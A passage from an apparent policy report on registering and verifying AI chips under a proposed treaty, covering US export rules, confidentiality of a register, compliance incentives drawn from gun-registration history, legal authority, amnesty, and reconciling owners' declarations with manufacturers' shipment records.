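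Sellers now need a license if they know that chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the treaty's limit. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in just over two weeks.

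The 512 chips in Rotterdam total about 8.1 million TPP, so a Chinese company could rent all of them without bringing the cluster over the threshold. But Morrison Foerster points out that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. With 246 more H100s at a linked site, the same customer would exceed the threshold. Anyone enforcing the rule therefore needs to know how sites are connected, as the treaty's inspectors would. They also need the name and ultimate parent of each large user, which the treaty's register has no field for.

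Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. To apply, they will have to disclose chips that may have been running for years. The duty can also apply to an operator that takes on such customers later, whether or not it was a party to the original sale. The applications will provide a rough census of chips in use, limited to those serving one kind of customer. Some operators may hesitate to apply, because the rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

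A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the party that exports or transfers the chips files reports. Because those reports are tied to exports and transfers, they could supply a register's first entries for new American-owned data centers in the five countries, but would leave out chips that arrived earlier and have not moved since.

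Host governments may want their own records. Malaysia said on November 12 that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of high-performance chips, according to Reuters, as cited in 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

The European Union already has a register of data centers, created to save energy. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred AI chips, report their location, ownership and electricity use each year. They do not list processors, and sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of which chips they used. China requires certain AI services to file with its internet regulator before the public can use them, but those rules do not require a company to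 file a model it trains for its own research. The EU could start a chip register from its list of data centers, and China from its list of services, but neither list records the chips themselves.

### Who may read it

A complete register would be valuable to people who should not have it. A competitor could work out how large a model a company could train, and could infer its plans from the transfer notices. Thieves would learn that hall 2 of a building in Rotterdam contained about $16 million of equipment, at 2025 prices, and which day part of it would be moved by truck. A military planner could use the location field to choose targets.

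Scher and colleagues partly intend this last use, because they expect the threat of disabling clusters to deter states from breaking out of the treaty. As a precedent for sharing the locations, they cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. But each still had missile submarines hidden at sea, whereas a state that declared all its clusters would have none hidden.

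A chip register can limit what it discloses by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The IAEA publishes the locations of power reactors but keeps states' detailed declarations of nuclear material confidential, and the EU publishes its data-center figures only as aggregates. A chip register could publish totals by country, show member governments the totals by site, and restrict serial numbers, rack positions and transfer dates to inspectors. Tiered access does not protect the data if someone breaks into the inspectors' database, so that database should not hold all of the most sensitive fields.

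An operator could register its chips without initially disclosing the entries by filing only a hash of each one. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work back from the string to the text. If inspectors later asked for the entry on chip 317, the operator would reveal it, and the inspectors would check that it produced the string they already held. The operator could not rewrite the entry after learning which one they wanted. Serial numbers follow patterns, so a rival might hash every plausible number and look for matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

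Inspectors would then need to visit only a sample of the chips. If 1 percent of the entries were false and inspectors could recognize a false one by visiting the chip, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time, however large the register. If only 0.1 percent were false, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

Nobody can add up chips from hashes, so the number of chips at each site would have to stay readable, and those counts are among the figures competitors most want. As Shavit recognized, sampling cannot catch an operator that leaves chips off the list.

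## Getting owners to comply: legal authority, payment, amnesty and penalties

An operator that leaves chips off the register has usually decided that hiding them is worth the risk. A government can influence that decision by paying owners who declare their chips, forgiving past offenses and punishing owners who hide chips. No country is known to have made all large owners register the AI chips they already hold. The closest evidence comes from guns, which several governments have registered or bought back long after they were sold.

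### What happened with guns

| Scheme | Guns registered or surrendered | Estimated stock | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut register, 2013 | About 50,000 | 115,000 to 372,000 | 13% to 43% |
| New York register, by 2015 | 44,485 | Perhaps 1 million or more | Perhaps under 5% |
| Canadian register, by January 2003 | 5.89 million | 7.46 million to 7.92 million | 74% to 79% |
| Australian buyback, 1996–97 | 643,726 | 0.8 million to 1.6 million | 40% to 80% |
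| New Zealand buyback, 2019 | 61,332 | 54,910 to 240,000 | 26% to about 100% |

Connecticut gave owners of military-style rifles until the end of 2013 to register them. The registration counts are fairly solid, but the two estimates of how many rifles there were are less reliable. *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) explains both estimates. The lower one takes 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998 and assumes that a quarter of the rifles were AR-15s, the most popular type. It leaves out private sales, so the true compliance rate was probably below 43 percent. The higher one comes from a gun-industry trade group that thought the register could never work.

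The same group supplied the only estimate for New York, according to The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015), which refers to a million owners, fewer than 24,000 of whom had registered. GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) reports that critics saw registration as the first step toward confiscation. One owner saw no need to register, and friends had told him not to bother. Connecticut gave owners little reason to fear discovery. Its top criminal-justice official told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state would not look for violators, because the law was meant to reduce the number of such guns over time, and that did not require a complete register.

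Canada estimated its stock of guns in advance to have a benchmark for registrations. For GPC Research's *Fall 2001 Estimate of Firearms in Canada*, interviewers telephoned 3,011 gun owners, found that they had 3.22 guns each on average, and multiplied by an estimated 2.46 million owners. Leaving out three big collectors cut the total from 7.92 million to 7.46 million. Government figures on openparliament.ca put registrations at 5.89 million in January 2003. The true compliance rate may have been lower than these numbers imply, since people who planned not to register their guns might well have told interviewers they had none. One minister later complained, also on openparliament.ca, that a government could raise the rate just by lowering its estimate of the number of guns.

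Canada's firearms program, which licensed owners as well as registering their guns, had cost a net C$946 million by March 2005. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) found that the agency in charge had never assessed the quality of its registration data.

Australia and New Zealand banned certain guns and paid owners for them, about A$500 each in Australia. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003) reports that police in Tasmania, where a mass shooting had prompted Australia's ban, thought they had collected 90 percent of the prohibited guns. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, the share may have been only half.

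The best evidence on the value of records comes from New Zealand. Its police had no list of most of the newly banned guns, so the compliance rate could be almost anything above a quarter. But they had ownership records for about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, owners had handed in 67 percent of these by February 2020 and police were processing claims or applications for another 28 percent, which left 817 guns to follow up.

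Records are less useful once they are out of date. A Canadian member of Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, cited an Auditor General's finding that owners had re-registered only half of the 1.2 million restricted guns listed in an older register. Some of the others may have been scrapped or sold years before, but nobody could tell which.

### What carries over to chips

Chip ownership is far more concentrated than gun ownership. The top 3 percent of Canadian gun owners held about 15 percent of the guns, while seven companies held 78 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies have auditors, shareholders and thousands of employees, so a false declaration would be hard to keep secret.

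The remaining owners held about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If they complied at Canada's rate of 74 percent, 1.2 million would stay unregistered, and at Connecticut's best rate of 43 percent, 2.6 million would. Even New Zealand's 95 percent would leave 225,000, more than enough for a forbidden training run if someone could network them. A partial register was acceptable in Connecticut because the state aimed to reduce the number of guns gradually, but it would not be acceptable for a halt on AI development.

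Compliance should be easier to get for chips than for guns, partly because manufacturers and server companies have sales records. Chips are also useful only with electricity, cooling and technicians. A thousand H100s need about 1.5 megawatts, judging by CoreWeave's figures. Chips also lose value quickly as newer models appear, whereas a gun can sit in an attic for decades and still work.

A covered cluster costs half a million dollars or more, which justifies sending an investigator after it but also gives the owner more to lose by giving it up. Owners would also have more reason to fear confiscation than New York's gun owners, who only suspected that it would follow registration. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues states in advance that chips will be taken into custody. A government might also want to hide its own chips, which was never a problem for gun registers.

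### Authority to demand reports

Under American law, a president could start a register without Congress. Cheng concluded that an executive order directing BIS to create one would be feasible immediately, but that BIS was badly underfunded and only Congress could give it more money. President Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry and which Congress must periodically renew. The maximum penalty for willfully ignoring such a demand is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is less than the price of one H100.

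Export-control law has much stronger penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, but it covers exports and transfers more clearly than it covers a chip that an American company bought and installed in the United States. Compulsory custody would almost certainly need a new statute. In recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic importance.

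A treaty would still require legislation, because most arms-control treaties bind governments and impose no direct duties on companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, became US law in stages. The Senate consented to it in April 1997. In October 1998, Congress passed an implementing act that made violations a crime and gave the government power to require reports and admit inspectors. The Commerce Department issued detailed rules in December 1999. Chemical companies then had to file declarations with the agency now called BIS, for the US government to pass on to the international inspectorate in The Hague.

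The process took more than two and a half years, although the convention required the first declarations within 30 days of taking effect. China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the convention took effect. To meet the chip treaty's 120-day deadline, the United States would have to pass the statute and write the forms before the treaty took effect.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Requiring owners to register their chips is not a taking, although publishing a company's trade secrets might be. Limits on what owners may do with their chips are harder to classify. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action, and they usually rule against the owner.

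Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when the government takes physical control of their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. An order to move servers into a government-run building looks more like that case than an order to leave them in place and admit inspectors does. Letting owners keep title and remote access, as the treaty does, would reduce the compensation due but might not eliminate it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to force owners to sell property at a fair price.

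A ban costs the government less if owners don't have to hand over what is banned. Reuter and Mouzos cite the legal scholar Frank Zimring's view that a new American gun prohibition would probably require an offer of compensation. But in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's uncompensated ban on certain rapid-fire gun attachments, partly because owners did not have to surrender them to the state. By that reasoning, a government could, without paying compensation, order owners to break up small clusters or sell them to approved buyers.

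Buying the world's entire stock of AI chips as of the end of 2025 would cost about $630 billion at the treaty's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. That estimate is probably too high, since newer chips cost less for the same computing power. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's "other" category would cost about $105 billion at the same price. A government would spend much less if it bought only small clusters whose owners did not want to keep them.

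The chemical weapons act is a useful model for disputes. It lets owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if international inspectors take their property without compensation. A similar clause for chips would let custody begin while the courts decided what the government owed.

### Self-incrimination and amnesty

The Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. A 1934 federal law required people to register weapons such as sawed-off shotguns unless they had acquired them legally, so the duty fell almost entirely on people who had already broken the law. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a man charged with possessing an unregistered shotgun could use this protection as a complete defense.

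Congress rewrote the law the same year. It opened a 30-day amnesty for existing owners and barred prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses. The Court upheld the new version in 1971.

A chip register would be less vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, and an employee who keeps a company's records cannot withhold them on the ground that they are personally incriminating. Most clusters above 16 H100-equivalents belong to companies. Individuals do have the privilege, but courts are more willing to uphold a duty that applies to everyone in a largely lawful activity, such as a driver's duty to stop and give a name after an accident.

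Two features could bring the problem back. If the form asked where the chips came from, an individual who had bought smuggled ones would have to confess or lie. If possession became a crime on day 121, anyone who registered on day 130 would be admitting to it. An owner who missed the deadline would then have a strong reason to stay hidden, unless there were a way to register late.

Granting use immunity addresses the self-incrimination objection. Prosecutors can still charge the owner with the offense, but they cannot use the declaration or any leads drawn from it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this protection was enough to compel testimony, provided that prosecutors could prove their evidence came from an independent source. Investigators already pursuing a smuggling ring should therefore seal a dated copy of their files before the register opens. An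 amnesty forgives the offense itself, so it is a stronger inducement, but it gives up cases that prosecutors might have won.

For chips, the best combination is probably an amnesty for possession and purchase, plus use immunity for what holders say about their suppliers. Holders could then name a smuggler without incriminating themselves, while organized traffickers would remain liable.

Most smuggled chips are outside the United States, so these constitutional rules give their holders little protection. A Chinese company that bought banned Nvidia chips may have little to fear from its own government, but the American government could read the register and impose sanctions. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled stock in China is a rough guide to how many chips might stay hidden for this reason. The treaty would need each member to promise not to prosecute or sanction anyone on the basis of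 a timely declaration.

Australia's experience suggests that owners are much more likely to come forward if they can keep their property. During a four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001, which offered no payment, owners surrendered 5,772 guns and registered 72,000, according to Reuter and Mouzos. An amnesty that let holders of smuggled chips keep ownership and use the chips in a monitored facility would probably attract more declarations than one that demanded surrender.

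Deadlines also have to be believable. Canada invited individual owners of newly banned guns to declare them by March 31, 2026, in return for compensation. Owners declared just over 67,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026). paNOW's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) notes that the government had set aside money for 136,000. In June, the government extended the amnesty, which was due to end in October, because of a legal challenge (Bronskill, *Feds extend gun amnesty while Supreme Court case plays out*, 2026), so owners who ignored the program have not yet faced a penalty, though they may have missed a payment.

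Amnesties can also encourage the trade they are meant to end. Reuter and Mouzos point out that a gun buyback guarantees a minimum resale price to anyone thinking of acquiring a gun, especially if people expect another buyback. A chip amnesty should therefore cover only chips bought before its announcement, and pay nothing, or well below the market price, for smuggled ones.

### Choosing the levers

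| Lever | Whom it influences most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Small owners with aging chips | Expensive; may reward smugglers |
| Subsidized hosting | Universities and firms that need computing power | Little appeal to anyone who wants secrecy |
| Withheld updates and warranty | Owners of new, complex systems | Installed software keeps working |
| Lender and insurer conditions | Cloud companies that borrow to buy chips | No effect on cash buyers |
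| Fines | Companies with assets | A shell company may be unable to pay |
| Forfeiture | Any owner whom inspectors find | No effect until then |

Under subsidized hosting, the government pays part of the cost of keeping and running the chips in a monitored facility. A hospital with three servers might value free electricity and maintenance more than keeping the machines on site.

Private companies could help pressure owners to declare their chips, at little public cost. A manufacturer could check the register before replacing a failed module, and a lender could treat an undeclared chip as a breach of the loan. Insurers could refuse to cover undeclared equipment against fire or theft. These measures would work well on the neoclouds, many of which borrow heavily, but less well on smugglers' customers, who already do without warranties and bank loans.

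The maximum penalty in law is a poor guide to the sentence an offender will receive. In New South Wales, possessing a firearm without a license carried up to two years in prison. In one study that Reuter and Mouzos cite, only 11 of the 284 people convicted of this as their main offense went to prison. Most received only a fine, which averaged A$439.

The US Constitution limits forfeiture. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to report when leaving the country. The Court found the forfeiture grossly disproportionate because the money was lawful and the only offense was the failure to report it. An owner of undeclared chips would make the same argument. The government's best reply would be that an undeclared cluster is dangerous in itself, and Congress could strengthen that reply by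 making secret possession the offense, rather than failure to report.

Exemptions for broken equipment can also create loopholes. Queensland at first let owners deregister "inoperable" guns, and two dealers sold a substantial number of them, which then reappeared in working order in other states. The treaty's rule that broken chips still count would prevent this.

### When hiding a cluster pays

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s that it could legally sell for $20 million before the regime begins. Let *D* be what the chips are worth to the company if it declares them, *H* what they are worth if it hides them successfully, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of discovery. If inspectors find the chips, the company loses them and pays the fine. Hiding is then worth (1 − *p*)*H* − *pF* on average, and it beats declaring when

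*p* < (*H* − *D*) / (*H* + *F*).

The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The $40 million fine is twice the chips' value, in line with US export-control law, which allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction.

| Situation | *D* | *H* | *F* | Hiding pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, forfeiture only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Half the value paid, forfeiture only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
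| No payment, large fine | 0 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Half the value paid, large fine | 10 | 20 | 40 | 17% |
| Full value paid, large fine | 20 | 20 | 40 | Never |
| Full value paid, but the black market pays 50% more | 20 | 30 | 40 | 14% |
| Full value paid, but a forbidden project is worth $100 million | 20 | 100 | 40 | 57% |

Forfeiture alone is a weak deterrent when declared chips become worthless, because the owner has nothing to lose by hiding them. Adding the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine would lower the chance of detection needed to deter hiding only from 100 percent to 99.95 percent. Paying owners and threatening a large fine work better together than separately. Payment is also more dependable than a fine, because a company whose only asset is the cluster could not pay a $40 million fine. Prison terms for the managers responsible would partly make up for this weakness.

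Discovery also becomes more likely over time. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding the cluster each year, they would have a 27 percent chance over three years and 34 percent over four. With a large fine and no payment, a company would come out ahead by hiding its chips for three years but not for four, if it gained nothing from them until the end. A company that secretly rented them out in the meantime could profit sooner, but each customer could also inform on it.

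The cases in the last row are the hardest to deal with. A developer that expects a forbidden training run to be worth several times the price of the chips will not give them up for their market value, and a fine of twice that value deters it only if discovery is more likely than not. A government hiding its own cluster would pay no fine, but it would have to weigh the chance that a rival would find the chips and what the rival would do next.

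## Reconciling declarations with manufacturers' shipment records

Inspectors are more likely to catch an owner who hides chips if they know that some are missing. The register cannot show this, because a hidden chip has no entry. Inspectors need a second list that the owner did not write, and the best candidate is the sellers' shipment records. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect the last few years of sales records from chip designers, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and server builders such as Dell and Lenovo. They expect these records to be very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more on its own territory, but not reliable enough for finding clusters of 100 or fewer.

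### The balance equation

Nuclear inspectors have made this kind of comparison for decades. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, defines the result as

*MUF* = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*.

*PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning of a period, *X* is everything added since, *Y* is everything removed, and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. The part in parentheses is the inventory that should be there according to the books. *MUF*, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that figure and the physical count at the end.

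The version for a country's AI chips is

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + shipments in − re-exports − returns − certified destruction − declared holdings.

The opening stock in the first balance is zero if the shipment records go back to the first relevant chip sold in the country. Later balances start from the last verified count, so earlier errors no longer affect them. The first balance is the hardest because it includes every error since sales began. It also uses declared holdings where the nuclear formula uses a physical count, so it is only as reliable as those declarations until inspectors have visited the sites.

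The same glossary entry distinguishes two kinds of material. Where a site handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, *MUF* should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Where a plant handles material in bulk, inspectors expect a nonzero *MUF* because they have to weigh or sample powders and liquids, and some material sticks inside the equipment. Chips such as the H100 are separate items that can be counted without estimation, so their *MUF* should be zero.

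Bad records can still produce a gap between declarations and shipment records. If a clerk enters a hundred eight-chip servers as a hundred chips, the record omits 700 chips. A forger can put one chip's serial number on another. It is also easy to count a chip twice, since Nvidia's sale to a server builder and the builder's sale to a hospital may involve the same chip. Counting each chip at only one point, such as when it enters the country, avoids this, and the other records can then be used as checks.

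### From the factory to the user

The shipment records start with very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Further down the supply chain, more parties hold records and the records get worse.

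| Stage | What the company there can document | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed and dies cut from them | Some dies fail testing, and the final buyer is unknown |
| Packaging | Finished packages and memory used | Scrapped packages |
| Chip designer | Serial numbers and first buyer | The first buyer is often not the user |
| Server builder | Which chips went into which server | Later repairs; sales through distributors |
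| Distributor | Sales to resellers | Usually no direct contact with the user |
| Reseller | Sales to users or to other resellers | Many small firms, often abroad |
| End user | Deliveries received and equipment held | An owner who wants to hide chips writes this record |

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or HPE, and the rest through middlemen. A handful of large distributors, including Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, supply many small resellers around the world, which sell to the users.

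For a direct export, an auditor can check many records against each other. The export license and the exporter's electronic pre-shipment filing give the parties, quantities and destination, which should match the air waybill or bill of lading, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. BIS can see the electronic filings, although the public cannot. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that its records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. In the equation's terms, BIS has much of *X*, less of *Y* and almost none of *PE*.

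Auditors usually lose track of chips when they are resold abroad. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them. US export law still binds foreign resellers, but an American auditor needs access to their books, and probably their government's cooperation, to trace the chips further. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip is not feasible. They would trace a random sample, mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because a determined smuggler can forge papers or hide behind shell companies.

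A treaty could go further than export control because member governments would have agreed to open their resellers' records to inspection. The random audits that Belfield proposes could then follow chips from the factory to the data center. If 3 percent of the chips shipped to a country were missing, a sample of about 100 shipment records would probably reveal that some were missing, but auditors would still have to find most of them.

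### A worked example

Suppose manufacturers have shipped 1,200,000 AI chips to a country. All the numbers here are invented.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped in | 1,200,000 |
| Re-exported | −60,000 |
| Returned as failed (0.45% a year for an average of 1.5 years) | −8,100 |
| Scrapped, with destruction certified | −5,000 |
| Declared by owners | −1,090,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **36,900** |

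The gap is 3.1 percent of shipments, but the true number of missing chips could be much higher or lower. The next table changes one entry at a time.

| Change | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|
| Returns were 1% a year | 27,000 |
| Returns were 2.5% a year | 0 |
| Returns were 9% a year | −117,000 |
| Re-exports were really 45,000 | 51,900 |
| Re-exports were really 90,000 | 6,900 |
| The maker sent 8,100 replacements but did not record them as shipments | 45,000 |
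| 1% of declared chips are duplicates | 47,800 |

Changing the annual return rate by one percentage point changes the result by 18,000 chips, so a modest error in the rate could hide the whole gap or create a false one. A negative result means owners declared more chips than the records account for, because of duplicates, unrecorded imports or an overestimated return rate.

Even a net difference of zero can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The 36,900 might be 50,000 shipped chips that nobody declared, minus 13,100 declared chips that no manufacturer recorded as shipped there. Inspectors should therefore match serial numbers one by one and investigate both kinds of mismatch.

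Matching declarations to shipment records can miss smuggled servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already smuggled to China. The serial numbers would all match the records, so only a physical check could expose the dummies.

### How often chips fail

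The 0.45 percent return rate in the example is an assumption. Most published failure rates are much higher, but they usually measure something other than chips sent back to the maker.

The best-known figures on GPU failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the run 148 times and GPU memory faults another 72 times. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this to an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, which would be 17.5 percent a year.

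The higher figure may include faults outside the chip. Meta's run used 21.2 million GPU-hours and had 419 unplanned interruptions of all kinds. That is one per 50,700 GPU-hours, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate. Lockwood's breakdown of the 419 includes 54 software bugs and 35 problems with network switches and cables. Even a GPU fault may lead only to a restart, without the chip being returned.

Evidence on how long GPUs last comes mainly from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 of them from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study by Ostrouchov and colleagues that found they lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing, and derives a failure rate of about 30 percent a year. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine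 survived three years, so fewer than about 1.7 percent failed each year. Cooling made a large difference, and so did the batch, since *GATE* notes that replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer than the units they replaced.

The estimates differ too much for a general failure rate to be used in the balance. Returns can instead be checked individually, because every returned chip has a serial number and the maker's repair center should have logged its arrival. A rate is still useful for spotting odd claims, such as one owner reporting ten times as many returns as others with the same model. Claims of mass scrapping also deserve suspicion. Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip introduced in 2020.

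Failures can also affect the declared total, because operators keep spares and may forget to list them. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied errors on a University of Illinois supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. If the owners in the example omitted spares equal to 5 percent of their declared chips, 54,500 chips would be missing from the declarations, more than the whole gap.

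### Where to look first

Investigators should begin with the explanations that are easiest to check, starting with timing. An average age of 1.5 years is consistent with steady shipments over three years, or about 33,000 chips a month. If owners declare only installed chips, and a chip typically takes a month to get from the border to a rack, deliveries in progress would explain most of the 36,900-chip gap. Asking importers and owners to report on the same date, and to include chips in crates and storerooms, would show how much of the gap comes from deliveries in progress and how much from spares.

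The next step is a computer search for duplicate serial numbers and servers entered as single chips, which may well widen the gap. Claimed returns and scrapping involve only 13,100 chips, so even if every one of those claims were false, the gap would rise only to 50,000. Re-exports are the bigger risk, and falsely claiming one is an attractive way to hide a chip because inspectors have no reason to look for a chip recorded as having left the country. The test of a re-export claim is whether the destination recorded the same serial numbers coming in.

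Baker suggests two safeguards against falsely reported removals. Inspectors or cameras would watch chips being destroyed, or owners would have to store them until they were obsolete. Storage is poorly suited to a halt on AI development, because old chips would still matter. Baker also suggests a minimum time between a chip's arrival at a site and its departure, so that an operator cannot always answer an inspector's request by claiming to have just shipped the chip elsewhere.

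After these checks, investigators can sort the remaining serial numbers by last recorded holder. Five missing chips at each of several thousand buyers would suggest careless paperwork, whereas 20,000 that passed through one reseller would justify a visit that day. The sort is also worth running early, because desk checks take weeks and a smuggler could use that time to move the chips again.

### The plutonium the United States could not find

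The United States has attempted a balance of this kind for its own plutonium. The Department of Energy published the first full account in 1996, covering the 50 years from 1944, and extended it to 2009 in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012).

| Metric tons | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced and acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used, discarded, decayed or transferred | −9.2 | −14.0 |
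| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| In stock | −99.5 | −95.4 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **2.8** | **2.4** |

The 1994 difference was 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the government had ever produced or acquired. It was enough for 350 bombs, assuming 8 kilograms per bomb, as the IAEA does.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, attributes the difference to plutonium stuck in equipment, waste that was hard to measure, spills and recording errors. In support, it notes that 68 percent of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were less accurate, and that the contractors handling the most plutonium had the largest differences. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because a busy plant would also be the easiest place to steal plutonium. The department did not rule out theft, and the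 chapter describes an investigation of every difference to make sure no plutonium had been stolen.

Much of the later progress came from physical work. Crews closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado recovered 0.3 tons, and work at the Hanford site in Washington State recovered another 0.1 tons. A review of waste shipped from Rocky Flats to Idaho between 1954 and 1970 raised the estimate of the plutonium in it from 332 kilograms to 1,101, which would explain most of the 0.9 tons still missing at Rocky Flats. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tons for all the plutonium discarded by 2009, compared with 9.7 tons in the government's update. If the higher figure is right, waste accounts for more than the remaining difference, and the government must have made more plutonium than it recorded.

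A government that owned the plutonium, ran the sites and kept them under guard still could not fully reconcile its records after 65 years. Under a chip treaty, the United States and China would each have to convince the other that a gap of this size in its own records was clerical. The 36,900 chips in the example are a slightly larger share of the total than the missing plutonium was, and measurement error cannot explain them.

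A persistent gap between declarations and shipment records damages trust because it makes an honest state with poor records look dishonest and lets a cheating state learn how large a gap inspectors will tolerate. If every annual balance came out 3 percent short, someone could divert 10,000 chips without that year looking unusual. The treaty could limit the damage by fixing in advance how large a gap triggers inspections. It could also require inspectors to keep unexplained serial numbers on a list until the chips are accounted for. A chip that turned up in a repair shop years later would then explain part of an old gap, or show where someone had been hiding chips.

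### When the shipment records are false

If a chipmaker stays outside the regime, its chips are missing from the shipment total. Any that owners declare will have serial numbers that match no member company's records, but if owners hide them all, the declarations can still match the shipment total. Members could search customs records for imports, but they would not find smuggled chips there. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter approach, in which members halt production at any chip factory they cannot track and normally refuse to send chipmaking equipment outside the regime. This works only while outsiders depend on members for the equipment.

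A government that controls its own chipmaker can make the company's shipment records match its declaration. The two estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 are 200,000 and 800,000 chips. If the higher one is right, China could report 200,000 shipped and 200,000 held, and the records would match even though another 600,000 chips, 16 times the gap in the worked example, were undeclared.

The United States could also pressure its companies to falsify records, although it would have more records to falsify. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and auditors check Nvidia's revenue. At the treaty's price, leaving out 100,000 H100s would mean disguising about $3 billion in sales. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, however, so the published accounts would not give Beijing a precise check. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified American projects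 bought most of their chips through traceable channels. They would let foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data but not read all of it, so the reliability of the check would depend heavily on who picks the samples.

Suppliers in other countries can partly check a state's own chipmaker. Each AI chip of a given model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' sales to a company limit how many chips it could have built. This check fails if the company had a stockpile of memory or if the memory makers are under the same government.

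For future production, Baker describes checks that do not rely on the company's books. Inspectors would put instruments on the chipmaking machines, track purchases of materials and monitor everything that enters or leaves the factory. A state would have to accept a permanent foreign presence at some of its most sensitive plants. Inspectors still could not use equipment installed in 2027 to determine how many chips had left the factory in 2025.

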